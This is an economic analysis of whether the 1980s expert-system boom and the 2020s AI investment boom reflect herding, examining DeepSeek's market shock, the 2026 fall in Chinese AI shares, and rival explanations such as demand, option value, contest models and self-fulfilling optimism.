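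Other companies set up their own AI departments, and by a common estimate corporate spending on AI had passed $1 billion a year by 1985. Japan's government began its Fifth Generation computer programme in 1982, Britain's followed with the £350 million Alvey programme, and DARPA planned to spend about $1 billion over ten years. In a later column for Communications of the ACM, Haigh called the result a government-funded bubble and dated the real AI winter, a two-decade slump, from its collapse.

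Many buyers ran their systems on Lisp machines, computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used. The market for these machines collapsed around 1987. Annual sales were probably below the half-billion dollars that popular histories give as the size of the industry. Manufacturers had sold perhaps 7,000 machines by 1988, which at $70,000 each would be $490 million over the whole decade.

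Companies could easily have copied one another into this boom, because Digital's savings were widely known while the cost of keeping XCON up to date was harder to see from outside. By 1987 the program had about 6,200 rules, and around half of them changed each year as Digital introduced new products. A company that bought an expert system because Digital had one, without checking whether it could afford the upkeep, was herding, but one that expected similar savings after studying Digital's results was learning from evidence, even if it expected too much.

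The governments' motives are clearer. Britain and the United States were openly responding to Japan, mainly because they feared losing an important industry. They would have had that motive even if Japan's decision had given them no evidence about whether the technology worked.

If a cascade was sustaining the AI boom of the 1980s, a credible public warning could have broken it. In 1984 two leading researchers, Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, warned a meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence that enthusiasm was out of control and disappointment would follow, but the boom lasted about three more years. Investors may have thought the warning weak or had evidence of their own that outweighed it.

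Copying explains why companies bought expert systems better than it explains why they stopped. The collapse of the Lisp machine market has a simpler explanation. By 1987 ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun could run Lisp well for much less money, and software suppliers were rewriting their products for them. This would have ruined the makers of Lisp machines even if every customer still wanted expert systems. By another common estimate, sales of all AI products grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, so demand seems to have outlasted the specialised hardware. Customers who later gave up their expert systems had often found out for themselves how much they cost to maintain. DARPA's cuts came after Jack Schwartz, who was sceptical of expert systems, took over its computing office in 1987.

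### DeepSeek and the American companies

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by about $589 billion. A week earlier, DeepSeek had released R1, a model that performed about as well as leading American ones and seemed to need much less computing power. If the hyperscalers had been in a cascade, this public signal should have made each of them rely on its own evidence again. Unless that evidence was all favourable, some of them should have cut their investment plans.

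None of the five did, and all of them spent more in 2025 than in 2024. They had already planned some of the increase before Nvidia's fall. Meta, for example, had announced a budget of up to $65 billion three days earlier, but it spent $72 billion. A week after the fall, Alphabet announced a plan to spend about $75 billion, and it ended up spending $91 billion.

This is only weak evidence against a fragile cascade. In the basic example, a herd usually recovers from one piece of bad news, and DeepSeek's model may not have been bad news for the hyperscalers. If the cost of using AI falls by 90% and people use it more than ten times as much, total spending on computing rises.

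In October 2026 Ma quoted Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at Solus Alternative Asset Management, who saw no more reason for alarm than in the earlier scares that the boom had survived. In the basic model, a cascade that restarts after bad news has the same 84.5% chance of success as before, so recovery alone is no reason for extra confidence. The growth in company earnings that Ma also reported is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on what other investors chose to do.

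### The fall in Chinese AI shares

China's STAR 50 index rose about 75% between April and June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value* (2026). It peaked on 30 June at more than 80 times expected earnings, then fell 40% in less than four months, which left it only about 5% above its level at the start of April. *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026), a Reuters analysis published in The Straits Times, also reports the 40% fall and an estimate that it erased $480 billion of market value. The ChinaTechNews.com article credits Reuters for its $480 billion figure, so it isn't an independent estimate.

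Reuters found no obvious trigger for the selling, although traders mentioned high prices, tax bills and the threat of foreign bans on Chinese data-centre equipment. A basic cascade needs some public news to break it, so the lack of a clear trigger fits Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel's model better. But their model is about investment in a technology, not share prices, which can fall simply because they were too high. Some companies also had specific problems. Shares in Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, which make optical parts, fell about 60%, partly because the American government was moving to ban them from supplying data centres in the United States.

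There is some direct evidence of copying. Chen Wensheng, a small business owner from Hainan, told Reuters that he bought into the rally because he saw official support for companies such as the robot maker Unitree, which had state-backed funds among its investors. He was treating other investors' choices as evidence. Small investors like him dominate the Chinese market, and their orders for Unitree's shares at its listing were 8,000 times the number available. But many of them may have hoped to resell quickly at a profit, since shares in the chip maker MetaX had risen 700% on their debut the year before. They could have hoped for that without believing that other buyers knew anything about robots.

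If American investors had been relying on equally thin evidence, the Chinese fall might have started a similar one in the United States. But by 27 October the Nasdaq index was only 6% below its record, and the largest technology companies kept their spending plans. American shares were also much cheaper, with the Nasdaq 100 trading at about 30 times the past year's earnings and the STAR 50 still at about 100 times after its fall. The lower valuations alone could have kept American investors calm, whether or not they had copied one another as prices rose.

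The Chinese government tried to stop the selling in July by having state-backed institutions support technology shares broadly. One fund that tracks the STAR 50 took in a record 13.8 billion yuan, according to The Straits Times' *China's state support for tech stocks* (2026), but prices kept falling. The government had more success on 27 November, when China's cabinet called for state-backed funds to play a greater part in steadying the market. The broader STAR Composite index rose 14.21% that day, according to Xinhua's *China's major stock indexes surge, chip shares rally* (2026). The cabinet had made a similar statement within the previous month, according to Liu's *China's State Council meeting calls for greater role by 'national team'* (2026). Traders who expect the state to buy have a reason to buy first, even if they have learned nothing new about what AI companies will earn.

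## Rival explanations: demand, option value, competition and self-fulfilling optimism

Four explanations could account for much of the boom without copying. Customers may want more computing power than exists. A modest chance of an enormous payoff may justify a large investment. Companies may be competing in a market with room for few winners. Optimism may raise investment enough to change the economy permanently. Each could also operate alongside herding.

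### Demand

Wachter and Wachter use capex to infer what companies believe about AI. A profit-seeking company buys equipment until the last dollar spent just breaks even. In their model, the amount of equipment a company wants is proportional to its productivity, so a company that wants twice as much as before must think its productivity has doubled.

Wachter and Wachter start from the $155 billion that the five hyperscalers spent in 2022. They assume that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year and that the 2022 spending just replaced it, which implies a stock of $620 billion. If productivity then rises by a factor *m*, the companies want a stock of $620 billion × *m*. In 2024 they must replace a quarter of the old stock and buy the additional equipment, and in each of the next three years they must replace a quarter of the larger stock. The total cost is $620 billion × (0.25 + (*m*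 − 1) + 0.75*m*). Wachter and Wachter put spending from 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion, which makes *m* about 2.7. About 44% of that sum is their own estimate for 2027, a year for which no company had issued formal guidance.

Herding would undermine this inference. In an information cascade, each company believes its investment will pay, but five budgets may rest on only two private signals. The 2.7 would then measure a belief based on little evidence. Reputational herding undermines the inference more, because managers approve spending they don't expect to break even. If the companies would have spent a third less without copying each other, the same formula would give 1.9.

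Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that they can identify only the productivity jump that managers believe in, which collective over-optimism or a race for market share could inflate. Applied to one company at a time, their method gives figures from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. The technology can hardly have improved three times as much for Oracle as for Amazon. Oracle started small and is trying to win a larger share of the market, which also raises its capex.

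Sales are more direct evidence of demand. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had revenue of $45.98 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 39% from a year earlier and its fastest growth since late 2021, according to ServerNews' *AWS нарастила выручку на 39 %, но ускорили развитие и конкуренты* (2026). AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud were all short of capacity, as Sean (2026) noted in *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud*. Fitzgerald reported that Microsoft cut its 2026 capex plan by $5 billion in October because other companies delivered capacity late, so the cut is not a sign of weak demand.

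Revenue at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has grown much faster. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17 billion for the quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Most of it came from customers who pay by the amount of data the models process, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). These customers can cut their spending quickly, so the revenue is good evidence of current demand but weaker evidence of demand in 2030.

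In April, Storm (2026) argued in *Russell's Teapot* that AI revenue could never cover the spending. He cited an estimate that Anthropic spent between $3 and $20 for every dollar it earned from customers. Anthropic's later accounts contradict that estimate, showing operating expenses of 91 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $1.03 in the third, when it lost $567 million. The third-quarter costs included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity.

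Storm's broader argument has more support. He expected AI companies' costs to grow faster than their revenue, and Anthropic's did in the third quarter, mainly because it had to buy expensive computing power at short notice. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is more than 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so it can afford this only if it keeps growing fast. Storm also doubted that customers gain much from AI. He cited a survey of 6,000 companies in which around 80% reported no measurable effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, although much of that period predates the current models.

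The hyperscalers face a similar gap. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier by Fitzgerald's count. If the equipment lasts four years, those purchases must bring in about $13 billion a quarter just to recover their cost, before electricity, staff and interest. AWS's quarterly revenue rose by roughly that amount from a year earlier. The other companies' sales grew too, and buildings last longer than chips, but current demand still doesn't cover current spending, so the companies are betting on future demand.

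### Option value

A large enough payoff can make that bet worthwhile even for someone who thinks it will probably fail. Suppose in the cascade example that a successful project returns five times the stake and a failed one returns nothing. An investor with a bad signal sees a 30% chance of success, so they expect to get back 1.5 times the stake. Everyone therefore invests regardless of their signal, as happens when hyperscalers fear building too little.

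Investors can make a collective mistake without copying each other. If a hundred investors each had one bad signal and didn't know about the others' signals, they would all invest, because one bad signal still leaves the chance of success above the 20% needed to break even. Two bad signals lower it to 15.5%, so an investor who knew about just one other bad signal would not invest.

Early investment may also give companies the option to expand. In Wachter and Wachter's model, a 50% chance of another productivity jump in the following year raises the stock of equipment that companies want by 78%, from $1.67 trillion to $2.97 trillion. They buy it before they know whether the jump will come. If it doesn't, annual investment falls from about $1.7 trillion to $0.7 trillion, assuming companies can adjust immediately. An investment boom could therefore end abruptly even if companies had not been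 herding.

Uncertainty also gives companies a reason to wait, because they can't easily recover money spent on a data centre. In the example with a 30% chance of success, investing now brings an expected profit of half the stake. Suppose the investor could wait a year, learn whether the project will succeed, and invest only if it will. If success still returns five times the stake, waiting brings an expected profit of 1.2 times the stake (0.3 × 4). Investing now is better only if waiting would reduce the return on success to less than about 2.7 times the stake.

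Chips lose their value within a few years, so a company can shrink by not replacing them. Leases are harder to escape. Microsoft's commitments on leases that hadn't yet started rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter. Option value can explain such early commitments only if waiting would hurt the company. Shortages are one reason it might. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* that scarce electricity and chips may lead companies to lock in future capacity through long contracts and so build too much. Competition is another reason, since rivals may take the market while a company waits.

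### Competition

In economics, a contest is a competition in which every company pays for its effort but only a few win the prize. In a simple version, *n* companies compete for one prize worth *V*, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A company that spends *x* while its rivals together spend *R* expects a profit of *Vx*/(*x* + *R*) − *x*. It should spend until one more dollar adds one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when *VR*/(*x* + *R*)² = 1. If the companies are identical, *R* is (*n* − 1)*x*, so each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*² and together they spend *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

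Five companies chasing a $1 trillion prize would therefore spend $160 billion each and $800 billion in total, or 80% of the prize. Each would expect a profit of only $40 billion. They would spend this much competing for the prize even though none had copied another or misjudged its value.

This contest doesn't explain why the hyperscalers raised their budgets together. A company's best budget is √(*VR*) − *R*. In the example, a company's four rivals spend a total of $640 billion. If one rival adds $100 billion, the company should cut its own budget from $160 billion to about $120 billion, because each dollar adds less to its chance of winning. With more than two equal companies, the best reply to a small increase by a rival is always a cut.

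Matched increases therefore need another cause. If all five companies decide that the prize is twice as large, they will all double their spending. They might revise their estimates after seeing the same sales figures, or because they took one another's budgets as evidence, which would be herding inside a contest. The companies may also have started well below the level of spending that the contest justifies. As long as a company's rivals together spend less than a quarter of the prize, its best reply to an increase in their spending is to spend more.

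*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper published in July, models a richer contest that unfolds over time between companies that borrow and hold stakes in one another. In the model, fitted to company accounts and disclosed deals, investment is around 1.5 times the efficient level. The ratio rises to around three when demand is less elastic, because customers then buy little more when prices fall, and new capacity mostly takes business from rivals. Applied to annual spending of $750 billion, those ratios would mean an excess of $250 billion to $500 billion a year.

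Debt makes a bust worse in this model. Companies that can't repay their loans have to sell their equipment, and the only likely buyers are other AI companies with the same problem. Prices fall, which increases everyone's losses. *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS bulletin from January 2026, judged the risks to the wider economy moderate but expected companies to rely more on borrowing as their plans outgrew their cash. Some companies are much more exposed than others. Storm put Oracle's debt at more than four times its shareholders' equity in March 2026, compared with less than 40% at the other hyperscalers.

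Companies often acquire stakes in one another through circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that agrees to buy its products. In September 2025 Nvidia said it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would buy millions of Nvidia's chips. Takshashila's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar: "most of the money will go back to Nvidia". The companies never finalised that deal, according to Storm, but in February 2026 OpenAI announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. In return, OpenAI agreed to use Nvidia's chips and spend $100 billion with AWS.

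Circular financing makes revenue a less reliable measure of demand, because an order that the supplier helped pay for is weaker evidence of what people will pay for AI than one the customer funded from its own sales. A rival that sees only the size of the order may mistake it for independent evidence of demand. If an AI company failed, a supplier that had invested in it would also lose both as an investor and as a seller.

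The contest explanation assumes that a few companies can win large and lasting profits. Storm expects cheap Chinese models to prevent this by making AI systems interchangeable. Anthropic has faced some pressure on prices. Cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its third-quarter revenue, which still rose by $5.4 billion from the previous quarter. Companies may also over-invest in pursuit of a prize that doesn't exist. The BIS's annual report describes a contest model in which AI turns out to be half as productive as companies hoped. In that case, the more they have already committed, the less the industry as a whole earns after capex and debt payments, and it can make a loss.

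### Self-fulfilling optimism

Excessive optimism may have a lasting benefit if it moves an economy to a larger stock of capital. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) describes an economy that can settle with either a small or a large stock. AI investment shifts income towards the owners of capital, who save a larger share of their income as they get richer, and their saving can sustain the larger stock. Both outcomes are consistent with rational expectations, but an economy that starts with little capital will remain at the small stock if investors price assets correctly.

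Temporary overvaluation can move the economy from one state to the other. High prices encourage companies to build, which adds capital and makes its owners richer. If the optimism lasts until capital passes a threshold, prices can fall without undoing the investment. Shareholders who bought at the top lose money, but workers end up with higher wages. If prices fall before then, the economy returns to its original state.

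The optimism could come from a cascade, but it could also arise without copying. If it came from a cascade, the boom would be more likely to end before the optimism fulfils itself, because modest bad news can stop a cascade. Reputational herding might be more likely to last long enough.

Data centres seem to fit poorly with a theory of lasting capital. At the rate of wear that Wachter and Wachter assume, only about 32% of today's equipment would remain after four years without replacement. The larger stock lasts only if owners keep replacing it, as savers do in Caballero's model.

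Caballero's model is also hard to test while the boom continues, because nobody can observe the threshold. It predicts that real interest rates will rise during the build-up. But Wachter and Wachter's model, in which the productivity gain is real, also predicts a rise, of about half a percentage point. In its annual report, the BIS attributed higher long-term government bond yields in 2026 to the conflict in Iran and concerns about public finances. Higher rates therefore don't favour Caballero's explanation over the others.

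### What bubble tests can detect

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reviews economists' statistical tests for bubbles. One group of tests checks many stretches of a price series for explosive growth, in which each rise tends to lead to a larger one. Another looks for prices that rise faster than exponentially while oscillating at ever shorter intervals. Both can identify unstable prices and help date when the instability began.

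Neither kind of test measures what an asset is worth. Suppose a share will pay $5 next year and investors want an 8% return. If they expect the payments to grow by 3% a year forever, the share is worth $100. At 5.5% growth, it is worth $200. A rapid doubling in price could therefore mean that investors became too optimistic, or that they had good reason to expect faster growth. Wang and Chen recommend also comparing prices with estimates of value, but those estimates depend on the same uncertain forecasts.

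Wang and Chen concluded in May 2026 that AI was a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the market. They were most concerned about highly valued private AI developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. They thought the valuations of the largest listed infrastructure companies were much better supported by revenue, citing Nvidia's $75.2 billion of data-centre sales in a single quarter. But those sales are largely other companies' capital spending, so they support Nvidia's share price only while that spending continues. Private AI developers are harder to test for bubbles because their shares don't trade daily on a public exchange.

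Bubble tests also can't show whether investors copied one another, since herding and overpricing can each occur without the other. Companies' decisions are more likely to separate the explanations. If a rival raises its budget and nothing else has changed, a company in a cascade may raise its budget too, while a company in a simple contest among several equal companies should cut its budget.

| Explanation | When investment rises | Response to a rival's increase | Response to bad news |
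|---|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | After others invest | Invest more, and expect more demand | Modest public news can stop it, though it often restarts |
| Reputational herding | After others invest | Invest more, even if own forecast is unchanged | Carry on while rivals do |
| Demand | When orders or sales forecasts rise | None, unless it reveals new orders | Cut as expected sales fall |
| Option value | Early if delay is costly, otherwise after waiting | None, unless it makes delay costlier | Little until the odds fall below break-even, then a sharp cut |
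| Competition | When the prize looks larger, with a rush to commit early | Usually a cut if the prize is fixed | Cut if the prize looks smaller, with forced sales by indebted companies |
| Self-fulfilling optimism | When asset prices rise | Depends on whether asset prices rise too | Early news reverses the boom, while later news lowers prices but leaves the capital |
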